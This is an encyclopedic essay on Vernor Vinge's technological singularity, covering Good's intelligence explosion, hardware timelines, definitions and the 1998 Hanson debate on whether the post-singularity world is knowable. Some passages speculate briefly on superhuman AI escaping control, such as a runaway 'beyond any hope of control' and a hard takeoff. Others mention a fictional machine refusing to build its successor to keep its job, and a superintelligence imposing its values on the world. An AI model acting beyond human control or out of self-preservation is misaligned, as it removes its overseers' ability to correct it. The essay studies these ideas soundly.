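# Vernor Vinge's technological singularity and its proposed triggers: artificial intelligence, networked minds and runaway nanotechnology

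## Where the idea came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which technology creates minds that surpass human minds, after which forecasts based on human experience stop working. The name comes from Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American mathematician and science-fiction writer who expected the event within decades. Artificial intelligence is the best-known proposed cause. Vinge also thought that computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, or that computers or biology might raise people's abilities enough to cause the singularity. Other writers have added molecular machines that copy themselves.

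Vinge earned a doctorate in mathematics at the University of California, San Diego, in 1971 and taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University until 2000, when he left to write full-time. He won five Hugo Awards, the best-known prize in science fiction. He first came to the singularity as a practical difficulty in writing fiction, and only later found that scientists had already said similar things.

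### A sequel nobody could write

In 1962, in his last year of high school, Vinge planned a story about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. He described the plot to his younger sister. Vinge recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* that she found it dull except for the chimpanzee on which the scientists first tried the device. So he wrote about the chimpanzee and saved the man for a sequel.

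Vinge's story "Bookworm, Run!" appeared in *Analog* in March 1966. Its hero, Norman Simmons, is a chimpanzee whose brain works together with an advanced computer, and an accidental connection gives him everything in the US government's files. In under six hours he escapes from the most secure base in the country, dodges an army and uncovers a spy whom the authorities had missed. The soldiers catch him mostly by luck. The general in charge wants to ban the device because nobody can outthink something that is by definition smarter, but he gives up on a ban when he learns that the Soviets have wired a dog to a computer. He also realizes that, unlike the earlier inventions that upset his world, this one increases the capacity to invent.

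Vinge never wrote the sequel. He once tried something like it, and John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, rejected it with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can say that a character is a genius, and can even show the results, but cannot write out thoughts that the author is unable to have.

Vinge took more from the rejection than a rule about writing. Writers of "hard" science fiction follow a technical trend to see what world it leads to. He had done that with computers and found himself "precipitated over an abyss", because the trend led to a character whom neither he nor his readers could understand. Mark Twain could have predicted television, Vinge wrote, but that kind of extrapolation is forever beyond a dog, and past a certain point it is beyond the writer too.

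SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* lists many ways around the problem. An author can keep the superhuman mind out of direct view by showing the change through its effect on animals, as "Bookworm, Run!" does, by showing it through people whom it has passed by, or by ending the story just before it happens.

### The name

Vinge's novella "True Names" (1981) takes place largely inside a shared, computer-generated world, and it was among the first stories to portray what other writers soon called cyberspace. He later cited it for the idea that a machine with hardware far weaker than a brain might have a mind of human quality, if its makers accepted that it would think slowly.

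Vinge told Reason in *Superhuman Imagination*, a 2007 interview, that he first spoke of the singularity in 1982, a year after "True Names", on a panel at the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's conference. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* quotes a later recollection of his argument there. If people ever built a machine with human-level intelligence, he reasoned, things would very soon be different, and the outcome would be in some sense unknowable because the creative impulse would no longer come from humans.

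Vinge published the idea in January 1983, in a column of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni*. He wrote that history would reach a point as impossible to see into as "the knotted space-time" inside a black hole. He thought the prospect already haunted some of his fellow writers. To set a story more than a century ahead, he argued, a writer now needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

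*Marooned in Realtime* (1986) does not rely on the war. Its characters spend long periods in stasis fields, bubbles in which no time passes, and the singularity seems to happen while they are inside. They emerge to find the rest of humanity gone and can only guess at what happened, so Campbell's objection would not apply to the novel.

Vinge made the full argument in March 1993 in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He described hard science-fiction writers as the first people to feel the effect, as "an opaque wall across the future" (Vinge, 1993). Earlier writers could place godlike minds millions of years away, but careful extrapolation now put them in the near future, and even stories about interplanetary travel seemed to be set beyond the wall.

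Novelists' trouble picturing a mind smarter than their own is weak evidence about technology. They can learn something from it about their method, and perhaps about how much they read one another. But it does not show that anyone will build such a mind, so Vinge needed other arguments for that claim.

### Singularities in mathematics and physics

In mathematics a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving and, in the simplest cases, runs off to infinity. Take

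f(t) = 1 / (10 − t)

and read t as time in years. At t = 0 the value is 0.1. At t = 9 it is 1, at t = 9.9 it is 10, and at t = 9.99 it is 100. At t = 10 the formula asks for a division by zero and has no value at all. Beyond that it gives negative numbers, which would be nonsense if the curve stood for, say, a population. Nothing in the early, gentle part of the curve looks alarming, yet the formula fixes the date of its own failure from the start.

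General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, also predicts singularities in black holes. In the simplest kind of black hole, it puts all the mass at a point of infinite density. Most physicists take this as a sign that the theory no longer applies there, not that the density is really infinite.

Vinge borrowed this second feature, the breakdown, and largely ignored the infinity. He told *Wired* in 1995 that he chose the word because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point", in an interview archived by Elon University.

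### Von Neumann's conversation

Vinge's 1993 paper credits John von Neumann with applying the word "singularity" to history before him. Von Neumann was a Hungarian-born mathematician who founded game theory and helped design the first electronic computers. After he died in February 1957, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote a memoir of him for the American Mathematical Society, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). Ulam recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

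Later writers have relied heavily on that one sentence, but Ulam gives no date for the conversation and does not quote von Neumann, so the phrase may be Ulam's own. He also wrote the memoir quickly. In a letter to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, he called the first draft "written in haste" (Ulam, 1957). In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a worse kind of point than the one in 1/(10 − t). Arbitrarily near it, a function comes as close as one likes to every possible value, so its behavior on the way there does not show where it is heading. It is unclear from the memoir whether either man intended this technical meaning.

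The sentence doesn't mention thinking machines. It comes directly after von Neumann's worry that people might lose interest in science and turn to other things. His 1955 Fortune essay, *Can We Survive Technology*, also described ordinary industrial acceleration. He argued that technology had spread over ever larger territories for two centuries, and that the size of the Earth now limited that spread. Vinge read him as "still thinking of normal progress". Vinge himself thought that only a greater-than-human mind could cause the singularity, and that faster progress alone would produce only a glut of riches.

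### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The missing cause is in a paper by I. J. Good (1916–2009), a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing as a wartime codebreaker. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a few sentences for it:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever.
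2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

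The fourth step does not quite follow from the third, because a machine that designs better than people do may not be able to design something better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers closed this small gap in *The Singularity* (2010) by adding the premise that people designed the first ultraintelligent machine. That machine is then something human designers can produce, so a designer that can beat the best human design can improve on it. The same reasoning applies to each successor, as long as each machine actually does what it is capable of. Even with this premise, the argument does not establish how large each improvement would be or how long it would take, and the word "unquestionably" obscures both omissions.

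Good answered two objections. A speaker on British television had said in 1962 that a machine with human intelligence would be pointless, since there is an easier and more usual way of making human brains. Good replied that this overlooked the intelligence explosion. If engineers could build a machine of human ability, he argued, they could build an ultraintelligent one for perhaps double the cost. He offered no calculation for that figure. The other objection came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. Good answered that such a machine could improve itself gradually instead. He also suggested a value for an ultraintelligent machine. He took another author's estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world and multiplied it by a million, adding that it was uncertain whether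 the value would be positive or negative.

He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine before the end of the twentieth century, but no one did. His guess about its design has proved much more accurate. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn from positive and negative reinforcement and handle ordinary language with ease.

Vinge wrote that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Good still pictured a machine that served its inventors, while Vinge thought such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

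Neither man should be treated as the origin of Vinge's idea. Vinge told Reason that he probably did not find Good's paper until the 1990s, and he said other science fiction, by Olaf Stapledon, Poul Anderson and Campbell, had pointed him in this direction. In 2001 he acknowledged that his thinking in the 1960s was a product of ideas that Good and others "had put into the air".

### Moore's law and the dates

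Good's argument includes no timescale. Vinge based his timescale on computer hardware, which had been improving exponentially for decades. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal period. A quantity that doubles every two years is 32 times its starting size after ten years, about a thousand times after twenty and about a million times after forty.

Moore's law is the best-known case. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling roughly every year, and American Affairs still states the law in that form. People usually have in mind the looser version that Reason gives, in which the computing power of new microprocessors doubles every 18 months to two years. The law describes a trend in one industry's output, and nothing in physics guarantees that it will continue.

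For the hardware trend, the 1993 paper cites the roboticist Hans Moravec and does not name Moore. Using the trend to predict when computers will match the brain requires knowing how fast computers improve and how much computing a brain does. The rate of improvement was fairly well established, but the brain's computing power was very uncertain. Vinge reports a workshop in August 1992 at which a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most participants expected parity in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. At Moore's pace, a factor of a thousand takes ten doublings, or 15 to 20 years, and ten billion takes about 33, or 50 to 66 years. The same trend therefore puts parity anywhere from about 2007 to 2058,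 depending on the estimate of the brain's computing power.

Vinge settled on about thirty years. He did not think matching the brain's hardware would be enough, since developing the software would probably involve many false starts. He expected the first self-aware machines to run on hardware well beyond the brain's. Chalmers regards software as the main bottleneck and hardware trends as a poor guide to dates.

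An exponential curve has no mathematical singularity, a point that popular accounts tend to blur. It climbs steeply, but it has a finite value on every date, and its shape is the same everywhere, so no year on it is special. A curve like 1/(10 − t), which goes to infinity at t = 10, appears only if the doubling time keeps shrinking. Chalmers quotes an example by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, in which machines take over the design of their own processors. Their speed doubles after two years of work, then after one year, because they now think twice as fast, then after six months, and so on. The periods add up to four years, by which time the speed would be infinite, though physical limits would stop the process well before that. Vinge could use Moore's law to estimate a date for the first superhuman machine, but any break in the curve had to come from machines improving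 machines, as in Good's argument.

### Stent's golden age

Vinge also described what failure would look like, and took the picture from Gunther Stent, a molecular geneticist who published *The Coming of the Golden Age: A View of the End of Progress* in 1969. Dickerson's review notes that the first four chapters, which cover Stent's own field, are titled "The Rise and Fall of Molecular Genetics". The rest of the book is about progress in general. According to Kirkus Reviews, Stent held that the belief in progress belonged to a particular kind of striving personality, which took satisfaction in work and in conquering a hostile nature. He thought progress was now succeeding so fast that it was using up the drive behind it.

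In Vinge's version, progress ends for an engineering reason. Each generation of chips is more complicated than the last, and designers can keep up only by handing more of the work to machines. If machine intelligence turned out to be impossible, or the brain far more powerful than most researchers supposed, that handover would stall. Vinge expected that hardware performance would then level off in the early 2000s. The world would have very powerful computers but no way to improve them further, and nothing would "wake up". People would probably call it a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. Vinge points out that page 137 of Stent's book names the development of greater-than-human intelligence as sufficient to overturn Stent's own forecast.

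## What Vinge meant by a singularity

Vinge defined the singularity several times between 1993 and 2010. The wording changed more than the idea did, but some of the changes affect what would count as a singularity.

### The definition from 1993 to 2010

In the 1993 paper, Vinge compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. He wrote that its precise cause would be the use of technology to create entities with greater-than-human intelligence. He called this event a singularity because it was "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

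Five years later the economist Robin Hanson decided that the idea needed closer criticism than it got in casual conversation. Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited 34 people to comment on it, and thirteen did. Vinge answered them one by one and began with two claims, which are still the clearest statement of his position:

1. The creation of superhuman intelligence is a plausible eventuality if technical progress continues for another few years.
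2. Superhuman intelligence would produce forms of progress that are qualitatively less understandable than the advances of the past.

Both claims are more cautious than the popular version of the idea. The first gives no date, and the second is only a comparison, which leaves open the possibility that people might understand something of the later world. Vinge told Hanson that this was the "mild form" of his view and that he still found it very credible. He was also intuitively drawn to a strong form, in which superhuman minds would be unknowable, but admitted he had no decisive argument for it.

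In a talk to the Accelerating Change conference, Vinge (2005) described the essential change as "the development of creativity and intellect that surpasses present-day humans". His best-known short definition is in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, where Vinge (2007) thought it plausible that technology would soon let people "create (or become)" creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension. He wrote that events after that would be as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". Vinge (2010) repeated the first sentence of this definition without the flatworm comparison, but he still expected the most intelligent beings of the later world to be beyond human understanding.

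The word "every" makes the 2007 definition strict. A machine that outdid all people at mathematics and engineering but wrote dull novels would not meet it, though someone could reasonably call that machine a greater-than-human intelligence in the 1993 sense. Anyone who wants to date the singularity has to choose between these readings, since machines may pass people in some abilities long before they pass them in others. The words "or become" allow for people who raise their own intelligence, so the definition does not require a separate machine.

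In 1993 Vinge had also distinguished two ways of being superhuman. "Weak superhumanity" means a humanlike mind that runs much faster, such as a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. "Strong superhumanity" means a mind that is better in kind, not just faster. Vinge found it hard to say what that would be like, so he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, but that the strong kind was a better guide to the world after the singularity.

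### Superhumanity, speed and infinity

Vinge wrote in a 1993 paper that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", but a few paragraphs later, in the passage on Stent, he called "the intellectual runaway" the essence. A superhuman mind could exist without setting off a runaway, so it is unclear from the paper whether a singularity requires a runaway.

In the 1998 exchange, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of Hanson's commentators, used "Verticality" to mean that technological development becomes extremely fast. Vinge replied that Verticality was "just a plausible side effect of the creation of superintelligence". On this account, runaway progress is a prediction about what superhuman minds would do. Vinge held that prediction with some confidence, but someone could reject it and still accept his definition.

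Vinge also applied the word to both fast and slow transitions. In the 2005 talk he described a soft takeoff, which takes years, so that people may even disagree about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff takes perhaps less than 100 hours and comes without obvious warning. He hoped for a soft takeoff but leaned toward a hard one. In *Signs of the singularity*, an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, Vinge (2008) imagined a research group whose experiment finally works and transforms the world "in just a matter of hours" (quoted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*).

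Vinge was firmest in denying that he meant anything would become infinite. Several commentators raised the mathematical sense of the word in 1998, and he told three of them that he did not intend it that way. He conceded that the false suggestion of infinity was probably the name's greatest weakness. He rather liked an alternative, "the transcendence", but worried about its religious associations. In 2005 he still defended "singularity" as a word for the point where a rule breaks down, "not necessarily" one where anything becomes infinite.

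The misunderstanding has persisted, and Vinge is partly responsible, since he also wrote of "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" in his 1993 paper. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg (2009) complained that many people take the term to imply a mathematical singularity and then dismiss the subject as unphysical. Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, found few if any writers who thought infinite progress plausible. He gave one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler, who proposed that life could process an infinite amount of information as a collapsing universe ended.

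### Von Neumann, Good and Kurzweil

In 2005 Vinge listed several possible comparisons for the singularity, including von Neumann's idea of ever faster progress. He thought the closest was perhaps the rise of humankind among the animals. The important feature of that event was the arrival of a new kind of mind, and faster change came afterward.

Sandberg describes a simple model, which he takes from Yudkowsky, in which machines overtake people without any acceleration. Human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence grows along a straight line:

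Y(t) = a + bt

Suppose that people score between 95 and 105 on some scale, and that machines start at 5 and gain two points a year. The machines need 45 years to reach the bottom of the human range and only five more to reach the top. Sandberg quotes Vinge's answer to the question of whether computers will ever be as smart as humans: "Yes, but only briefly". People are much better at noticing differences near their own level than differences far below it, so they would see decades of little progress and then a sudden leap, even though the machines improved at a constant rate. The model leaves out a great deal, but it shows that Vinge's event could happen without von Neumann's acceleration.

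Good's intelligence explosion is a chain of machines, each designing a better one. Vinge's first claim needs only one superhuman mind, so the event he defined would occur even if that mind could not design a better one and Good's explosion never followed. Vinge did expect the chain to follow, because he saw no reason why superhuman minds would not create still more intelligent ones, on a still shorter timescale.

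Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, is now at least as closely associated with the word "singularity" as Vinge is, but he means something else by it. In Sandberg's summary of Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", biological evolution and technology are one continuous process in which each stage provides better methods for the next, so progress grows exponentially. Success also attracts more resources, which raises the rate of exponential growth. When one method runs out, as the shrinking of transistors eventually must, another replaces it and growth continues.

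Vinge agreed with much of this as a description of the years before the singularity. In 2005 he also pictured the hardware trend as lying on top of the curves of many individual technologies. But he trusted that trend only until machines smarter than people arrive, while Kurzweil saw such machines as part of a pattern that began with life itself and still describes progress after they arrive.

### Three sortings of the term

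By the late 1990s the word already had enough meanings that people were trying to sort them. Sandberg's early attempt, which another of Hanson's commentators, the Australian writer Damien Broderick, reported in 1998, has three varieties:

- In the Transcension, people turn into something completely different and unknowable, by enhancing themselves or by moving their minds into computers.
- At the Inflexion Point, progress that follows an S-shaped curve reaches its greatest speed and begins to slow down.
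- The Wall, or Prediction Horizon, is the date after which people can no longer predict or understand much of what is going on.

Vinge told Broderick that the wall was "part of what I wanted to convey" with the term. The other part was superhuman intelligence, which none of the three varieties treats separately. By 2009 Sandberg had collected nine meanings of the term, from self-improving technology to a crisis caused by excessive complexity. He put Vinge's 1993 essay under "prediction horizon" and listed the emergence of superintelligence separately. Vinge's meaning includes both, and Sandberg noted that the essay uses the term in several senses.

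Bostrom's 1998 classification fits Vinge better. It separates Verticality from two other claims: Superintelligence, that someone will create superhuman intelligence, and Unpredictability, that there is a point beyond which people can foresee almost nothing. Bostrom thought that Vinge believed all three, but was unsure which belonged to the definition. Judging by Vinge's replies, Superintelligence is the core of the definition and Verticality is optional, while a milder form of Unpredictability is a consequence he expected from Superintelligence.

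Yudkowsky sorted views of the singularity into three schools in a 2007 post, "Three Major Singularity Schools", on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong one.

- **Accelerating Change** is Kurzweil's school. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, which let forecasters date new technologies with fair precision.
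- **Event Horizon** is Vinge's. Its core claim is that minds better than human will make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict what such a mind will do without being at least as smart, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable.
- **Intelligence Explosion** is the school of Good and of Yudkowsky himself. Its core claim is that smarter minds can use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction.

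Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose someone extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the computers of 2099. The strong Event Horizon claim rules this out because the forecaster is trying to outguess a superior mind, and the strong Intelligence Explosion claim does so because progress would by then run much faster than the old trend. Many popular writers on the singularity combine Kurzweil's curves, Good's feedback and Vinge's unpredictability in the same paragraph, apparently without noticing the conflict.

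Yudkowsky credits Vinge with the original meaning of the term. But Yudkowsky's strong Event Horizon claim, that the future is absolutely unpredictable, goes further than the claim Vinge defended in 1998, which was only that progress would be less understandable. Refuting absolute unpredictability therefore does not refute Vinge's milder claim.

### Testing the definition

Greater-than-human intelligence is essential to what Vinge meant by a singularity. Suppose factories could make almost anything on demand, medicine cured most diseases and the economy doubled every year, but nobody was smarter than people are today. A writer who defines the singularity by the speed of change would say that it had arrived, but Vinge would call this only a glut of riches.

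If superhuman minds existed but most people's jobs, laws and families changed slowly, the situation would still meet the definition of a singularity. Vinge's second claim is about how well people can understand the progress that superhuman minds make, not how quickly that progress reaches everyone else. The case fits poorly, however, with the abstract of his 1993 paper, which forecasts that the human era will end shortly after superhuman intelligence becomes possible. In 1998 the physicist Michael Nielsen suggested that superintelligent machines might have little interest in dominating the areas of life that people care about. Vinge found it plausible that humans and superhumans could live side by side, and added that people might not even recognize the new creation as an intelligence and might take it for another force of nature.

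In the hardest case, superhuman minds arrive and somebody has correctly forecast what they do. Bostrom asked Vinge whether, in a nearly identical case, there would have been no singularity or one whose nature Vinge had misjudged. Bostrom considered the issue purely verbal but worth settling so that people would not misunderstand one another. The second answer seems closer to Vinge's usage. In 2007 he used the word for the creation of the new minds and made the flatworm comparison about the events that follow. If those events proved easy to foresee, the singularity would still have taken place, but Vinge would have lost his reason for calling it that.

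A few successful forecasts would not refute the mild claim. A forecaster might be right about how much energy superhuman minds use and wrong about everything they use it for. Refuting the claim would require forecasts based on human experience to work about as well after the singularity as they did for the railway or the telephone, and those forecasts were not always good. The claim is hard to test because Vinge never said how much less understandable progress after the singularity had to be.

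### Vinge's lists of triggers

Vinge published several lists of the ways in which technology might produce superhuman intelligence. The table compares five of them.

| Proposed trigger | 1993 | 2005 | 2008 | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People closely linked to computers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People improved by biology | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
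| Large computer networks | Yes, with their users | Yes, the internet itself | Yes, with humanity | Yes, with humanity | Yes, with humanity |
| Countless small networked devices (Digital Gaia) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nanotechnology | No | No | No | No | No |

Many of the differences between Vinge's lists come from how he grouped the triggers. In 1993 he used "intelligence amplification" for both networks and computer interfaces. In 2005 he used it for interfaces and biology, and listed the internet separately. He left biology off the 2010 list, perhaps because, as he said in the same talk, biological life has its virtues but "doesn't have legs" in this context. He had restored it to the list by 2012.

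The only real addition is Digital Gaia, a mind that might form from sensors, processors and moving parts spread through people's bodies and everything they make. Vinge came close to this idea in 1993, when he wrote that if networks reached into enough embedded devices, it might seem as if "our artifacts as a whole had suddenly wakened". In 2005 he listed it separately, as "fine-grained distributed systems", and by 2010 he considered it a credible path.

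In 1993 Vinge gave the variety of routes to the singularity as a further reason to expect it, and in 2010 he called this variety one of the strongest arguments. The argument's strength depends on how independent the routes are. If five routes all required the same undeveloped software, they would make the singularity little more likely than one route would.

### How nanotechnology joined the list

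Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of billionths of a meter. In discussions of the singularity, it usually means the more ambitious idea of molecular machines that build objects by placing atoms or molecules one at a time. Vinge's 1993 paper cites *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book in which the engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized this idea, but mentions nanotechnology only as a danger. Paraphrasing Drexler, Vinge wrote that governments with such powerful tools might decide they no longer needed citizens. In the 2007 talk, he listed molecular assemblers among the advances that would probably not appear if AI did not.

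Writers other than Vinge made nanotechnology part of the singularity, and no single one seems to have been responsible. Damien Broderick's book *The Spike*, first published in Australia in 1997, helped. He renamed the event after the shape of a graph on which progress shoots upward, and he attributed our inability to imagine what would follow to the pace of change, a thousand or even a million times the usual rate. In his comment for Hanson, he pictured machines that would let people make their own goods instead of stealing someone else's. In the same debate, Bostrom called superintelligence and nanotechnology the two most important technologies and thought that either would fairly soon lead to the other.

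The broader meaning then spread to general audiences. When the Long Now Foundation hosted a talk by Vinge in 2007, its announcement described his own idea as the acceleration of "computer tech, biotech, nanotech" toward an unpredictable transformation of humanity (quoted in Portigal). Britannica's entry on the singularity also presents nanotechnology as one of the key technologies behind it.

The addition does not fit Vinge's definition, in which a trigger has to produce a mind. In 1998 he agreed with Bostrom that nanotechnology without superintelligence would not lead to a singularity. The addition does make sense for anyone who defines the singularity by the speed of change, since machines that could build almost anything might speed up many kinds of change.

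## Whether the world after it can be known

Vinge called the arrival of superhuman minds a singularity because he did not expect people to understand what followed. He and his critics used "unknowable" for claims of very different strength:

- Total ignorance: people can learn nothing useful about the later world in advance, however hard they think about it.
- Reduced understanding: people can understand the later world less well than earlier generations could understand the results of past revolutions, such as the spread of industry.
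- Unforeseeable details: people cannot say which inventions will appear, in what order, or what daily life will be like.

Almost everyone accepts that the details of the future are unforeseeable, but that was also true in 1900, so it is no special reason to speak of a singularity. Vinge was attracted to the stronger claim that nothing can be known about the world after a singularity, but the claim he was ready to defend was that people would understand it less well. In his 2007 talk, he wrote that a singularity makes long-term thinking impractical "almost by definition". That would follow if people could know nothing about what comes after. If they merely understand less, planning becomes harder but may still be worth doing.

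Understanding is also different from prediction. A meteorologist understands storms but cannot say where one will be in a month, and a patient can predict that a drug will work without knowing how. The mild form of Vinge's claim is about understanding, while most of his critics argued about prediction.

### Vinge's grounds

Vinge's usual argument compares people with animals. He used the flatworm and the opera in 2007. David Orban (2024), in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, published an interview from 2008 in which Vinge said that a goldfish could not understand what the two of them were doing that afternoon. The argument has three premises:

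1. A goldfish cannot understand human affairs at all.
2. Superhuman minds will be about as far above people as people are above animals.
3. No mind can understand another that is so far above it.

If superhuman minds surpassed people as far as people surpass other animals, people would be unable to understand those minds or what they do. Vinge considered a gap of this size very likely, but he offered no way to measure it. He also used goldfish and chimpanzees interchangeably in the comparison, although the conclusion depends heavily on the choice of animal, since a chimpanzee understands a good deal about the people around it.

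Hal Finney, a contributor to the 1998 discussion, pointed out that even insects get by among humans. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people who might catch them, and lice and cockroaches thrive around humans. Finney concluded that people might predict a few simple things about superhuman behavior without understanding the thoughts behind it. People would then not be totally ignorant, but they could still fail to foresee serious dangers, just as cockroaches can't foresee insecticide.

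Vinge's other argument is about the self and doesn't depend on the size of the gap. In his 1993 paper, he asked what would happen when pieces of a self could be copied and merged, and when a self could grow or shrink. He developed the idea in a short essay for a 1996 science-fiction convention and attached the essay to his replies to the critics. People exchange thoughts only through speech and writing, which carry little information, so their minds stay separate. Bacteria, by contrast, swap genes across very different types, and the genes of a losing strain can live on in the winner. Companies also merge and split, and can keep what a failed rival had learned.

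The essay imagines a worldwide system of billions of connected minds, many of them superhuman. They combine to work on a very hard problem, then break up into smaller minds, perhaps of human size, for jobs that need mobility. Human ideas of death, identity, and good and evil assume that minds stay separate and keep roughly the same size, so they would fit Vinge's imagined world badly.

This is a better argument than the goldfish, because it identifies something that people would find hard to understand. But it also undermines the strong form of his claim, because Vinge described the supposedly unknowable world in a few pages that an ordinary reader can follow. He seems to have noticed this, since he introduced the essay, with a smiley, as one "possible flavor of unknowability".

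When Hans Moravec met Vinge at the 1982 conference, he agreed with him on everything except the name, because he thought the change would seem smooth to anyone taking part. "I intend to ride that curve," he said, according to the interview with Orban. By 2008 Vinge accepted that his claim might become moot if people grew smarter along the way. In 1998, though, he had compared the change to an embryo becoming a child. The child is in some sense the same creature, but it would be strange to say that the embryo had come to understand childhood. In the same way, Moravec's successor might understand the later world without Moravec ever having done so.

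### The debate of 1998

Hanson invited Good, Stent and Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, to comment, but none of them did. After Vinge's replies, an open discussion ran from September 6 to 20 on the Extropians email list, whose members hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. Vinge remarked that people normally doubted whether anyone could build a machine with human-level intelligence. These critics mostly accepted that it was possible, but disputed the claim that the world after the singularity would be unknowable.

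Hanson rejected the third premise of the animal argument. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, and that humans crossed that threshold when they acquired general language. The theory of computation similarly distinguishes general systems, which can express a very wide range of claims, from narrow ones. A mind that is general in this sense should be able to grasp the outline of a greater mind, given a detailed enough explanation. Hanson noted how much people had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious thought, and that groups already understand things that no single member does. He expected foresight to weaken gradually with distance, as it always had, rather than stop at a fixed point.

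Vinge had only intuitions to offer against Hanson's position, but when he restated it he added a qualification, that a human-level mind could understand higher ones "perhaps slowly". The slowness could matter a great deal, because if a mind thought a million times faster than a person, the person would need about 2,700 years to go through one day of its thought.

Damien Sullivan, another commentator, made the most ambitious case for human understanding. He argued that people seem able to act as universal computers, which can carry out any procedure that any other computer can if they have enough time and memory. A greater mind would then differ from a human one as a computer with a large memory differs from one with a small memory. People would be unable to understand its thoughts only if the difference were like that between a computer and a wristwatch, and Sullivan saw no evidence of such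 a difference above the human level. He concluded that an open-minded person could understand anything a superhuman did, "given time and data".

Those four words are consistent with most of what Vinge feared. Sullivan accepted that beings who think a thousand times faster might arrive and overwhelm everybody else. Carrying out a procedure is also not the same as understanding it. A clerk with a pencil could work through a chess program's instructions for years and learn nothing about chess. Vinge did not answer the argument from computation directly. He replied that he didn't expect superhumans to explain why anything exists or to compute with infinite numbers, two feats that Sullivan had doubted. He also wondered whether his own optimism was too "homey and conservative".

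Nick Bostrom was more concerned with what total ignorance would imply. If nobody can know how present actions affect the later world, nobody has a reason to steer the singularity toward one outcome rather than another. That implication does not disprove the claim of total ignorance, but Vinge did not accept it. He told Hanson that in a soft takeoff it would be "a matter of life and death" to speculate about superhumans. He told Orban that if the transition took years, human choices would matter to the outcome. Neither statement makes sense unless people can know something about the effects of their choices.

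Bostrom also offered some predictions. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a large fraction of the speed of light. If several independent minds competed, economics would predict some of their behavior. His most general argument was about values:

1. People will create the first superintelligence, so they can influence what it values.
2. It will not change its most basic values merely because it is intelligent. Bostrom saw nothing implausible in one that wanted only to turn matter into park benches, though he could not imagine why anyone would build it.
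3. It will be powerful enough to make the world fit those values.
4. So anyone who knows its values knows roughly where the world is heading.

Bostrom called this the track hypothesis, because each possible set of values would put the world on a track toward a particular end state. The first step is the weakest because it assumes that the creators give the machine the values they intend, and Bostrom acknowledged that a serious mistake would break the argument. He also granted that someone might know the goal, such as maximizing pleasure, and still be unable to work out what the universe would look like or how it would feel to live there. In that sense, he wrote, superhuman minds might be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. Vinge suggested that higher technologies might allow styles of thinking "radically different from ours", a phrase Hanson quoted back to the email list.

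Michael Nielsen pointed out that prediction does not require certainty. Before the 1996 US presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. On this view, total ignorance would mean having no reason to think any future more likely than another. Nielsen thought the laws of physics already provide such reasons. Relativity implies that anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send them into the past, so he thought it very unlikely that any mind could do so. In 1982 two groups of physicists showed that quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states. They used only facts known since the 1920s, which suggests that people can still find new limits in existing theories.

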